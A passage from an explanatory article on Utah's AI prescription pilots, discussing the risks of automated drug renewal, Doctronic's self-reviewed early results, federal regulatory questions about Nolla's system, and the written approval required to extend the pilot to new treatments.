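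Renewing a drug can be unsafe even though a clinician has already chosen it. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) points out that the patient's condition may have changed, a laboratory test may be overdue, or another doctor may have added a drug that interacts with the one being renewed. As with the forgotten allergy, a physician who sees only what the AI saw would miss these changes too. Early results from the renewal pilot came from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, though the state has since started an independent review.

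The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive its own rules for such pilots but not federal ones, and questioned whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

If Nolla later wants its AI to prescribe pills, a good record with creams will be only weak evidence that it can do so safely, because pills can cause harm that patients don't notice and can't easily reverse. Under the agreement, Nolla can't extend the pilot to new treatments unless all the parties approve the change in writing, which takes much more thought than clicking "don't ask again".
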